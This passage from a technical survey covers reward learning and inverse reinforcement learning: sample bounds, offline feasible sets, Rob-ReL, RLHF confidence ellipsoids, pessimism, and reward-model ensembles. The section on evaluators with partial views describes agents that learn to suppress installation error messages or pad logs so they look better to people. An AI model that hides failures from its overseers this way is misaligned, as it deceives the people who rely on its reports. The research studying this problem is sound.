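3. Follow that policy for a number of episodes and update the estimates.

AceIRL needs at most $\tilde{O}(H^5 R_{\max}^2 nk/\epsilon^2)$ samples, the same bound as for uniform sampling with a generative model. Here $\epsilon$ limits the error in return from the starting state, so states that are hard to reach matter little. The later lower bound has an extra factor of $n$ but does not contradict this one, because Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli classify AceIRL's guarantee as the easier kind, which compares one reference reward from each set. They also note that AceIRL may return rewards outside any fixed range.

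In the simulations, methods with equal worst-case bounds needed different numbers of samples. The table shows the average number of samples until the learned policy's regret fell below 40% of the range between the best and worst returns. The greedy version of AceIRL explores where its current uncertainty is highest.

| Environment | Generative model, uniform | Random exploration | AceIRL, greedy | AceIRL, full |
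|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Small grid | 43 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

Having to explore increased the data needed almost sixfold in the first two environments, even for the full algorithm. Careful exploration did not help in the small grid, where every state is close.

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, give nearly optimal sample sizes for both exploration and recorded data, under stricter measures of error. They treat the feasible set as the outputs of a function that turns each choice of $V$ and $A$ into a reward, as *Reward Compatibility* (2025) explains. This lets them compare the true and estimated functions input by input instead of comparing sets. They also prove that the learned rewards transfer to a new environment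 if it is similar enough to the old one.

### Recorded data and the levers nobody pulled

Most applications start with a fixed dataset, which may lack some state-action pairs. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove in *Offline Inverse RL* that the feasible set is then not learnable, even from infinitely many recordings, because whether the expert is optimal depends on where the untried actions lead, which the data don't show.

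They propose two sets that the learner can estimate. Let $\mathcal{P}$ contain all transition models that agree with the true one on every recorded pair, and let $\mathcal{F}_{p}$ be the feasible set under model $p$. Then

$$\mathcal{F}^{\text{inner}} = \bigcap_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\mathcal{F}_{p} \;\;\subseteq\;\; \mathcal{F} \;\;\subseteq\;\; \bigcup_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\mathcal{F}_{p} = \mathcal{F}^{\text{outer}}.$$

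The inner set contains the rewards that explain the expert's behavior no matter where the untried actions lead. The outer set contains the rewards that explain it for at least one possibility of where those actions lead. Lazzati and colleagues prove that these are the tightest learnable subset and superset of the true set.

Suppose the learner has only recordings of the two-room animal, which starts in the cold room, crosses once and then stays. The recordings never show it staying in the cold room or crossing from the warm one. The rewards below are in the order cold-stay, cold-cross, warm-stay, warm-cross.

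| Reward | In the inner set? | Feasible? | In the outer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | yes | yes | yes |
| (0.3, 0, 1, 0) | no | yes | yes |
| (0, 1, 0.6, 0.5) | no | no | yes |

The inner set excludes the second reward because "stay" in the cold room might open the door. The animal could then collect 0.3 on its way to the warm room, and crossing would not be optimal. Under the third reward, an animal in the real rooms should shuttle back and forth to collect the reward of 1 for entering the warm room. But if "cross" did nothing in the warm room, staying there would be best, so the recordings don't rule this reward out.

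The inner set suits imitation because every reward in it makes the expert's policy optimal. It is never empty, because it always contains the reward that assigns 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others. For a worst-case guarantee, the learner should use the outer set, since the inner set may exclude the target reward.

With finite data, the inner estimate can include rewards outside the true feasible set, and the outer estimate can exclude rewards that belong to it. Lazzati and colleagues give two algorithms. IRLO estimates both sets with a number of samples polynomial in the size of the problem and the required accuracy. PIRLO uses more samples, widening the outer estimate and narrowing the inner one so that, with high probability, the true feasible set lies between them.

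Rarely tried actions are nearly as troublesome as untried ones. One of the paper's distances weights errors by how often each state-action pair appears in the data. Converting a guarantee in this distance to the max norm can multiply the error by $1/\rho_{\min}$, where $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest visiting probability among the recorded pairs. If some action appears in one trajectory in a thousand, this factor is at least 1,000.

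### Rob-ReL: estimating the worst-case loss

A learner with a known application can skip the whole set and estimate only the loss it cares about. Lazzati and Metelli do this for the comparison of two policies, where the uninformativeness is half the range of possible gaps in return. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, accepts demonstrations from experts who lose at most a declared amount $t$, as well as hard preferences between trajectories or policies. It has three stages:

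1. Estimate each policy's occupancy measure $\hat\eta$ from the share of its recorded trajectories that visit each state-action pair at each step. For every environment with a demonstration, explore to estimate the transition probabilities as well.
2. Find the smallest value $\hat m$ and the largest value $\hat M$ of $\langle \hat\eta^{1} - \hat\eta^{2}, r\rangle$ over the estimated feasible set.
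3. Output the midpoint $\hat x = (\hat M + \hat m)/2$ with a worst-case error of $\hat I = (\hat M - \hat m)/2$.

Only demonstrations require the transition probabilities, because the learner has to work out the best return the expert could have achieved. A preference between policies just compares two occupancy measures.

For the second stage, Rob-ReL uses a primal-dual subgradient method. Write each piece of feedback as a constraint $c_i(r) \le 0$ and give it a price $\lambda_i \ge 0$ for violating it. To find $\hat m$, the algorithm works with the function

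$$L(r,\lambda) = \langle \hat\eta^{1}-\hat\eta^{2},\, r\rangle + \sum_i \lambda_i\, c_i(r).$$

It repeatedly takes a small step in $r$ that lowers $L$ and a small step in $\lambda$ that raises it. If a value leaves its permitted range, it is moved back inside. At the end, the algorithm averages the rewards it has visited and computes the gap in return under that average. The search for $\hat M$ uses the same procedure, except that the step in $r$ raises $L$ and the step in $\lambda$ lowers it.

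In the three-action example, the expert plays $a_1$ and loses at most $t$, so the only constraint is $\max(r_1,r_2,r_3) - r_1 - t \le 0$. To find the smallest possible gap $r_2 - r_3$, the search starts with all rewards at zero and first raises $r_3$. Once $r_3$ exceeds $r_1$ by more than $t$, the constraint's multiplier rises and starts to push $r_1$ up. The search settles where $r_2 = 0$, $r_3 = 1$ and $r_1 \ge 1-t$, which gives $m = -1$. By symmetry $M = 1$, so the output is 0 with a worst-case error of 1.

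The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat x - \text{true gap}| \le I + \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad |\hat I - I| \le \epsilon.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, each policy's dataset needs at most

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{nkH^5}{\epsilon^2\xi^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

trajectories, and exploring each demonstration environment takes a similar number with $n + \log(1/\delta)$ in place of $\log(1/\delta)$. The new symbol $\xi$ comes from an assumption called Slater's condition, or strict feasibility: some reward must satisfy every constraint with a margin of at least $\xi > 0$.

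This assumption excludes optimal experts. An expert's regret is never negative, so if $t = 0$, no reward satisfies the constraint with any margin. The margin matters when chance affects the data. Suppose that every action leads to a fair coin toss and the target reward is 1 for tails. If 48% of the expert's recorded tosses came up tails, the expert's return appears to be 0.02 below the best possible return of 0.5. With $t = 0$, the learner would reject the target reward because of this chance shortfall.

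A tolerance of $t = 0.1$ would absorb this error, but the margin $\xi$ cannot exceed the smallest $t$, so the factor $1/\xi^2$ in the bound would be at least 100. The tolerance also admits rewards that an optimal expert would have ruled out, which raised the uninformativeness in task A from 0 to 0.1.

### When to collect more of the same data

Rob-ReL computed the robust estimate in the simulated road example, where Alice's feedback left an error of up to 0.82. Lazzati and Metelli ran this example with the exact policies and transition probabilities, so the error comes entirely from ambiguity in the feedback, apart from any small error left after 1,200 steps of the search. More recordings of the same policies could not reduce this ambiguity, but a new comparison from Alice might.

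*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems*, the version presented at ICLR in 2026, adds simulations in which the algorithm must estimate everything from samples. In the runs below, Lazzati and Metelli gave it one demonstration, two policy comparisons and two trajectory comparisons. The table shows the average error in each output, plus or minus its spread.

| Environment | Data | Error in $\hat x$ | Error in $\hat I$ |
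|---|---|---|---|
| 3 states, 3 actions, 5 steps | few samples | 0.07 ± 0.04 | 0.09 ± 0.05 |
| 3 states, 3 actions, 5 steps | ten times as many | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.02 ± 0.02 |
| 100 states, 10 actions, 15 steps | few samples | 0.13 ± 0.07 | 0.33 ± 0.19 |
| 100 states, 10 actions, 15 steps | more samples | 0.04 ± 0.03 | 0.06 ± 0.05 |

In the small environment, ten times the data reduced the errors by a factor of three to five, roughly in line with the usual $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate. If the estimate of the uninformativeness is off by 0.33, as in the third row, reporting $\hat I$ alone may give too strong a certificate. Combining the two parts of the guarantee gives a safer figure, $\hat I + 2\epsilon$.

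This sum also helps the learner decide what to collect next. If $\hat I = 0.82$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the certified error is 1.22. Four times as many samples would halve $\epsilon$ and lower the certified error to about 1.02, but more samples could never lower it below about 0.82. Once $2\epsilon$ is small compared with $\hat I$, the learner should look for a different kind of feedback.

Demonstrations from different environments can reduce ambiguity about the reward, but each environment adds new sampling error. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner first cycles through the available environments until it has a reliable estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations in whichever environment should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. The transfer guarantee holds for any new dynamics, and the rate at which the error falls does not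 depend on how many environments were available.

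## Preference learning: from reward error to policy performance

The bounds for finite data grow with the number of states and actions. A language model has too many possible prompts and answers to sample them all, so developers rely on generalisation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with a high predicted reward, including many unlike any that a person has judged.

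### What a comparison of two answers reveals

In the terms used so far, a prompt $x$ is a state, an answer $y$ is an action, and the problem ends after one step. As with trajectories, a Bradley-Terry comparison with $\beta = 1$ depends only on the difference in reward between two answers, here to the same prompt. Adding a constant $c(x)$ to the reward of every answer to that prompt leaves these differences unchanged, so comparisons can determine the reward only up to a constant that depends on the prompt, however many comparisons people make.

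This is harmless for RLHF itself, which usually maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the language model before RLHF, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it. The solution is $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\lambda)$, and $c(x)$ cancels when the probabilities are normalized. By the criterion of Skalse and colleagues, comparisons are therefore enough for this application, though not for uses that compare scores across prompts.

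| Use of the learned reward | Does $c(x)$ matter? |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several answers to one prompt | no |
| RLHF on single answers | no |
| Comparing two models' average scores on the same prompts | no |
| Sending every answer below a fixed score to a human reviewer | yes |
| Finding the prompts that a model handles worst | yes |
| Adding up rewards over the turns of a conversation | yes |

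Suppose the true rewards are 2 for an answer about history and 0 for an answer about tax. A reward model that adds 5 to every answer to the tax question fits the comparisons equally well. But a reviewer who reads the lowest-scoring answers would see the history answer instead of the tax answer.

The last row of the table matters for training because, in a conversation, the second prompt depends on the first answer. If people only compare replies to the same conversation so far, each possible conversation has its own free constant, and a policy that maximises total reward may steer users towards conversations whose constants happen to be high. Comparing whole conversations with the same opening leaves only one constant per opening, and the policy can't influence the opening.

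Comparing answers to different prompts can also fix the constants. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that their analysis allows this. But it is hard to say whether a good poem is better than good tax advice. A third option is to assume that the reward depends only on features of the answer. Comparisons within prompts can then also determine differences between prompts, but only because of that assumption.

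### The confidence ellipsoid

With finitely many comparisons, even the reward differences are uncertain. Zhu and colleagues study this for linear rewards $r_\theta(x,y) = \theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$ with $d$ known features. For a language model, $\phi$ is typically the output of the network with its last layer removed.

Let $z_i$ be the difference in features between the two answers in comparison $i$. A feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out of every $z_i$, so the data say nothing about its weight. The predicted probability of a win is $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-\theta\cdot z_i})$, and the best-fit $\hat\theta$ minimises the negative log-likelihood $\ell(\theta)$. The curvature of $\ell$ is

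$$\nabla^2\ell(\theta) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_iz_i^\top \;\succeq\; \gamma V, \qquad V = \sum_i z_iz_i^\top.$$

If feature vectors have length at most $L$ and weights at most $B$, then $|\theta\cdot z_i| \le 2LB$ and $\gamma = 1/(2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB})$. (The lemma in the paper prints $LB$ instead of $2LB$, but its proof has the correct value.)

Let $\theta^\star$ be the true weights, $\Delta = \hat\theta-\theta^\star$ the error, and $g$ the gradient of $\ell$ at $\theta^\star$. Since $\hat\theta$ fits at least as well as $\theta^\star$,

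$$0 \;\ge\; \ell(\hat\theta)-\ell(\theta^\star) \;\ge\; g\cdot\Delta + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\Delta^\top V\Delta.$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\sqrt{\Delta^\top V\Delta} \;\le\; \tfrac{2}{\gamma}\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1}g}.$$

The gradient is pure noise, because it adds up the gaps between each answer and its true probability. The expected value of $g^\top V^{-1}g$ is at most $d/4$, and a concentration inequality turns this into a guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

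$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)^\top V(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)} \;\le\; K, \qquad K = \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{d+\log(1/\delta)},$$

where $C$ is a universal constant. The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$. (If the comparisons never vary in some direction, $V$ has no inverse, and Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix.)

The ellipsoid's half-width along one of its axes is $K$ divided by the square root of the comparisons' total squared variation along that axis. Suppose 1,000 pairs of answers differ by one unit in length and in nothing else, while 10 pairs differ by one unit in accuracy. Then

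$$V = \begin{pmatrix}1000 & 0\\ 0 & 10\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{half-widths } \frac{K}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.03K \;\text{ and }\; \frac{K}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.32K.$$

The weight on accuracy is ten times as uncertain as the weight on length, even though the dataset has 1,010 comparisons. For nearly tied answers, the usual standard errors are $2/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.06$ for length and $2/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.63$ for accuracy.

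The constant $K$ is often too large for practical use. With $LB = 1$, $1/\gamma$ is about 10, but with $LB = 5$ it is about 22,000, because a person who almost always gives the same answer reveals little about the size of the difference in reward. For nonlinear rewards, the error bound of Zhu and colleagues also includes a term that does not shrink with more data.

### Which answers to compare next

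To choose comparisons using the ellipsoid, Zhu and colleagues recommend the pair of answers with the largest $z^\top V^{-1}z$, which is the pair whose difference the data cover worst. This rule is a greedy form of D-optimal design, because a new comparison multiplies the determinant of $V$ by $1 + z^\top V^{-1}z$ and a larger determinant means a smaller ellipsoid. In the example, another comparison of lengths multiplies the determinant by 1.001, and another comparison of accuracy multiplies it by 1.1.

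A smaller ellipsoid is useful only if it is narrower in a direction that affects the choice. Suppose the learner must choose between a long, inaccurate answer and a short, accurate one, whose features differ by $u = (1,-1)$. The standard error of the difference in reward is $2\sqrt{u^\top V^{-1}u} \approx 0.64$. A hundred more comparisons of length leave it at 0.64, while a hundred more comparisons of accuracy reduce it to 0.20. A design that minimises this standard error for the answers the learner might choose never includes questions about irrelevant features. A learner should prefer EVOI to information gain about the whole reward for the same reason.

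Neural reward models have no exact ellipsoid, so learners substitute an ensemble, a set of reward models trained from different random seeds. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) compared two ways to choose questions with an ensemble, information gain and disagreement, using recorded trajectories from simulated control tasks. Disagreement is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of ensemble members that predict the first trajectory will be preferred.

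In theory, ensemble disagreement can favor questions that yield little information. If half the members give the first trajectory a 51% chance of being preferred and the other half give it 49%, disagreement is at its maximum, but the answer yields only 0.0003 bits. In the experiments, disagreement still outperformed the alternatives. Perhaps such pairs were rare, or a small ensemble estimates probabilities too roughly for information gain to work well.

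Shin and colleagues also found that, on many standard benchmarks for learning from recorded data, replacing all rewards with zero or another constant gave policies as good as those trained on the true rewards. The recordings already contained good behaviour, so a good policy on these benchmarks was not evidence of a good reward.

### Low average error, high regret

A reward model can predict nearly all comparisons correctly and still produce a bad policy. Suppose a prompt has a terrible answer with a true reward of 0, which makes up 0.1% of the training data, and the best answer has a true reward of 1. A reward model scores the terrible answer 1.5 and every other answer correctly. Its average error on the training distribution is $0.001 \times 1.5 = 0.0015$, but a policy that maximises the learned reward gives the terrible answer every time and has a regret of 1. Maximising the learned reward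 favours overestimated answers, even ones that are rare in the training data.

Two conditions restore a guarantee. Let $\epsilon$ be the average absolute error under the data distribution $\mu$.

- **Every answer is common enough.** If $\mu(y \mid x) \ge \rho$ for every answer, no answer to a single prompt has an error above $\epsilon/\rho$, so regret is at most $2\epsilon/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.001$, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00005. For a language model, $\rho$ is practically zero.
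- **The policy stays close to the data.** If the learner considers only policies with $\pi(y \mid x) \le M\mu(y \mid x)$ and picks the one with the highest learned reward, it loses at most $2M\epsilon$ compared with the best of them.

Best-of-$N$ sampling draws $N$ answers from $\mu$ and keeps the one with the highest score. It satisfies the limit with $M = N$, so its average error is at most $N\epsilon$. The KL penalty in RLHF is a much weaker limit. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, a policy can make some answers up to $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ times as likely as before.

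The problem can persist even with unlimited data if the data cover the wrong comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example that has four answers and two features that matter, whose true weights are −1 and 0.1.

| Answer | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b_1$ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | $n-1$ against $b_2$ |
| $b_2$ | (1, 0) | −1 | $n-1$ against $b_1$, one against $b_3$ |
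| $b_3$ | (0, 0) | 0 | one against $b_2$ |
| $b_4$ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

The person prefers $b_2$ to $b_3$ with a probability of 27%. If that happens, the only evidence about the first feature says that it is good. The best-fit reward then favours $b_1$ or $b_2$, which loses at least 1, and further comparisons of $b_1$ with $b_2$ cannot correct the mistake. The expected regret is thus at least 0.27 in large samples. (Zhu and colleagues state a looser bound of 0.1.)

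### Pessimism and coverage

Their remedy is to value each policy by the worst weights in the ellipsoid. Let $u_\pi$ be the policy's average features minus a fixed reference vector $v$. The pessimistic value has a simple form:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\theta \text{ in ellipsoid}} \theta\cdot u_\pi = \hat\theta\cdot u_\pi - K\sqrt{u_\pi^\top V^{-1}u_\pi}.$$

The learner picks the policy with the highest $\hat J$. In the example, with $v = 0$, an illustrative $K = 3$ and an unlucky fit of about $(1.4, 0.1)$, the penalty is about 3 for $b_1$ and $b_2$ and zero for $b_3$. For $b_4$ it is $3/\sqrt{n-1}$, because the comparisons of $b_1$ with $b_2$ measure exactly the feature that distinguishes $b_4$ from $b_3$. With 10,000 such comparisons, $b_4$ has a pessimistic value of 0.07 and the learner picks it. With 100, the learner picks $b_3$ and loses only 0.1.

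The proof splits the regret of the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ into three parts, with all returns measured relative to the reference:

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\pi^\star)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle part is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ has the highest pessimistic value. The last is at most zero because a pessimistic value never exceeds the true one while $\theta^\star$ is in the ellipsoid. Only the underestimate of the optimal policy remains, so

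$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 2K\sqrt{u_{\pi^\star}^\top V^{-1}u_{\pi^\star}}.$$

The square root measures coverage. It is small if the data include many comparisons that vary in the direction separating the optimal policy from the reference. The data do not need to cover bad answers, since a pessimistic learner can reject them without estimating accurately how bad they are. Replacing $\pi^\star$ with any other policy gives a similar bound, so the learner does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well.

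The reference vector is necessary because comparisons leave a constant in the reward unidentified. If two answers have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, comparing them gives no information about the first weight. A lower bound on either answer's absolute reward would therefore be extremely low, though this uncertainty does not affect the choice between them. Subtracting $(1,0)$ from both feature vectors removes this uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

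Pessimism applies the maximin rule to returns relative to the reference, so it is overly cautious, as maximin is. Lazzati and Metelli instead use minimax regret. When few comparisons cover an answer, pessimism may pass over it even if it is probably better. Pessimism is still the better rule if falling far below the reference would be worse than missing an improvement.

RLHF rarely uses an explicit ellipsoid, but Zhu and colleagues argue that their analysis justifies RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty keeps answers within the range the data cover.

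### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The results so far assume that the person sees everything that affects the reward. But an AI agent may do much of its work in the background, and people then judge only what they can see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what can be learned from such judgements.

In their model, the person sees observations $o$ instead of the full trajectory $\tau$, forms a belief $B(\tau \mid o)$ about what happened, and compares expected returns under this belief. If $G$ lists the return of every trajectory and $\mathbf{B}$ is the matrix of beliefs, the person's choices depend on $\mathbf{B}G$ alone.

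Standard RLHF does not account for this and learns how good each trajectory looks. Lang and colleagues compare a policy that maximizes apparent but not true return with one that maximizes true but not apparent return. They prove that, if observations are a fixed function of what happened, at least one of two things must be true. Either the person overestimates the first policy more than the second, which they call deceptive inflation, or the first policy has lower true return but is underestimated less, which they call overjustification.

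For example, an agent that installs software can suppress error messages. If the person seldom suspects that a silent log hides a failure, suppressing errors looks better than reporting them. In a second example, a silent log could mean a successful installation or no installation. If the person tends to assume the worst, the agent learns to produce long logs that the person would rather not read.

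Suppose instead that the learner knows $\mathbf{B}$ and accounts for it. Let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that turns a reward function into returns. With unlimited comparisons, another return function $\tilde G$ fits the feedback exactly when

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker\mathbf{B}\,\cap\,\operatorname{im}\Gamma,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The kernel, $\ker\mathbf{B}$, contains the changes in return that average to zero under every belief the person might hold. The image, $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, contains the return functions that some reward function can produce. Lang and colleagues call the intersection the ambiguity. Unlike shaping, it can change which policy is optimal.

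A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose a person who sees one believes with 90% probability that errors were displayed and with 10% that they were suppressed. If the feedback fixes the average return under this belief at 5, the returns for displaying and hiding errors could be 5 and 5, 6 and −4, or 4 and 14, and the last pair favors hiding them. If returns must lie between −10 and 10, hiding could be better by up to 5.6 or worse by up to 16.7. The minimax-regret policy then hides errors a quarter of the time, and the feedback's uninformativeness is 4.2.

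In the example with long logs, the person cannot detect one change to the returns, but no reward function that scores states one at a time can produce that change, so the ambiguity is zero. Lang and colleagues prove that when the ambiguity is zero, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the learned returns.

They tested both approaches in four simulated settings, two for each example. Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four, while the learner that knew the person's beliefs found the optimal policy in three. In one of those three, some ambiguity remained according to the theory, and they attributed the success to luck. They also constructed a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does, so accounting for the person's view does not guarantee a better policy while ambiguity remains.

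### Ensembles as a measure of ambiguity

Researchers have to estimate uncertainty in large reward models indirectly. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the predominant method. Another method fits a Gaussian posterior around a single model's parameters. Some reward models predict a variance along with each score, but this captures noise in people's judgements. Other methods use only the gap between two scores, which shows how close a choice is but not how uncertain the estimate of that gap is. Neither the variance nor the gap measures how much the model could learn from more feedback.

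In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained ten reward models based on Gemma-2B-it with the same data and settings. The models gave very different scores to the same answer about who created Superman.

Such a spread can overstate or understate the ambiguity. One reward model might score two answers 2 and 1, and another might score them 5 and 4. The variance of each answer's score across the two models is 2.25, though the models agree on the difference between the answers, which is all that the comparisons identify. Subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt would remove the variance caused by this constant offset. But models with the same starting network and data may make the same mistake about an unfamiliar answer, so their agreement is weak evidence that the score is right.

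Banerjee and colleagues use the variance $\sigma^2(x,y)$ to make RLHF more cautious where the ensemble disagrees. Their method maximises, on average,

$$\hat r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The paper gives the optimal policy for a closely related constrained problem as proportional to $\pi_0\exp(\hat r/(\beta\sigma^2))$, where $\beta$ is here a multiplier. This formula is wrong when the variance differs between answers, because adding a constant to every reward would change the policy. The correct solution subtracts a prompt-dependent number from $\hat r$ before dividing by the variance. The experiments don't rely on the formula because they optimise the objective directly.

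The team trained 80 policies with the method and 80 with ordinary RLHF for each of seven combinations of language model and reward model. In the combination with the ten-member ensemble, the policy was GPT-2 and a larger reward model served as a proxy for the true reward. The share of policies no better than the original model was 29% with ordinary RLHF and 5% with the method, while the average true reward did not differ significantly (0.31 and 0.34). In the other six combinations, the share was 5 to 29 percentage points lower with the method.

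The GPT-2 result is the most relevant. For the other six results, a prompted language model gave an interval for each score, the training reward was drawn at random from that interval, and the midpoint was treated as the true value. This tests robustness to random noise of a known size, which is easier to handle than uncertainty about what people want.

A good uncertainty estimate should also identify which predictions are likely to be accurate. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tested this on three preference datasets by scoring each reward model on the half of the samples where it was most confident. The paper's own method did best throughout. Ensembles, dropout (switching off random parts of a network) and conformal intervals (ranges calibrated on held-out data) generally beat a random choice of samples, but their performance varied across datasets and metrics.

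Other work replaces the ensemble with an approximate posterior. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) learns a distribution over hidden components of the reward and favours sparse explanations to make the reward harder to exploit. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) learns a distribution over the probability that one answer beats another. Since that probability depends only on the difference in reward, the prompt-dependent constant can't inflate the distribution's spread.

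### Auditing a language model with Bayesian IRL

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) treated a trained language model as the demonstrator and tried to recover the reward behind its training. They used RLHF to make several small models less toxic, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. For each prompt, they paired a completion from the trained model with one from the original and assumed the first was preferred under a Bradley-Terry model. They fitted a reward that was linear in fixed text features, starting from a Gaussian prior, and approximated the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight.

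They measure ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, which is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the squared volume of the ellipsoid that the covariance defines. They split the data into five rounds and used each posterior as the prior for the next. For Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant was −196 with a single round of inference and −897 with five, though accuracy was similar.

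Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers. If the reward has one weight for each, the fall means that the typical standard deviation of a weight shrank by only about 16%. The order of the data does not affect an exact posterior, so the sequence's advantage must have come from using more data or from the approximation.

The approximation is weakest where the reward is ambiguous. Suppose two features always change together in the data, so that comparisons determine only the sum of their weights. If each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1 and the sum is measured with a standard error of 0.1, the true posterior standard deviation of each weight is 0.71. The approximation, which treats the weights as independent, gives 0.10 because it can't represent a trade-off between them.

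The test on policies is more persuasive. Bou and colleagues retrained the original model using the average reward from the posterior. The policy trained on the first round's reward learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or breaking off. Policies trained on the rewards from rounds two to five wrote fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training with the classifier did. More evidence helped, but the experiment does not show that the log-determinant could have predicted when the reward became safe to use.

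Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a completion's reward and the completion's distance from the training data. The method largely guarantees this, because the variance of a linear reward with independent weights is a weighted sum of squared features, much like a squared distance. They found that probabilities for pairs were consistently better calibrated than scores for single texts, which fits the theory, since comparisons directly identify only differences in reward.

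### Does accuracy predict policy quality?

Most benchmarks score a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy alone can be a poor guide to the policy that RLHF produces.

Accuracy does not measure how far apart a reward model scores different answers. A reward model could rank all answers correctly but give almost the same score to every answer that the language model is likely to write, which would leave almost no signal for training. Razin and colleagues measure this signal by the variance of the reward over the language model's own answers, and prove that the time RLHF needs for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $\text{variance}^{-1/3}$. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times larger.

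In the main experiment, ArmoRM, a strong reward model, served as the true reward and was used to label all the comparisons. The team trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the UltraFeedback dataset and answers from the policy, a Pythia-2.8B language model. They built a sixth by compressing the true reward without changing its ranking of answers, and put all rewards on the same scale.

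| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on dataset answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The perfectly accurate but compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, one of the learned rewards worked better than the true reward.

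The negative correlations come from a few rewards, including one built to be accurate but uninformative, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship varies with the choice of reward models. The advantage of high variance also fades with longer training. The true reward earned by a policy trained on a learned reward levels off sooner and may fall as the policy exploits errors in the learned reward.

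The best reward model also depends on the language model being trained. In experiments with four public reward models and several policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families, different policies gained most from different reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training on it raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise as much. A benchmark that ranks reward models without reference to a policy cannot capture this dependence.

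Accuracy matters more when no policy is trained on the reward. Best-of-$N$ sampling uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, however small the differences between the scores.

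## When the assumed model of the person is wrong

All the measures so far rely on the target reward being in the feasible set, which is certain only if the behavioural model is right. Suppose the expert in the three-action example always plays $a_1$ but the target reward is $(0.5, 0.7, 0)$, so the expert loses 0.2 each time. A learner that assumes an optimal expert rules out the target, reports a worst-case loss of 0 for task A, copies the expert and loses 0.2. A learner that allows for an expert who loses up to 0.2 would play the same action but report 0.2, so the stricter assumption lowers the reported loss without adding any knowledge about the reward.

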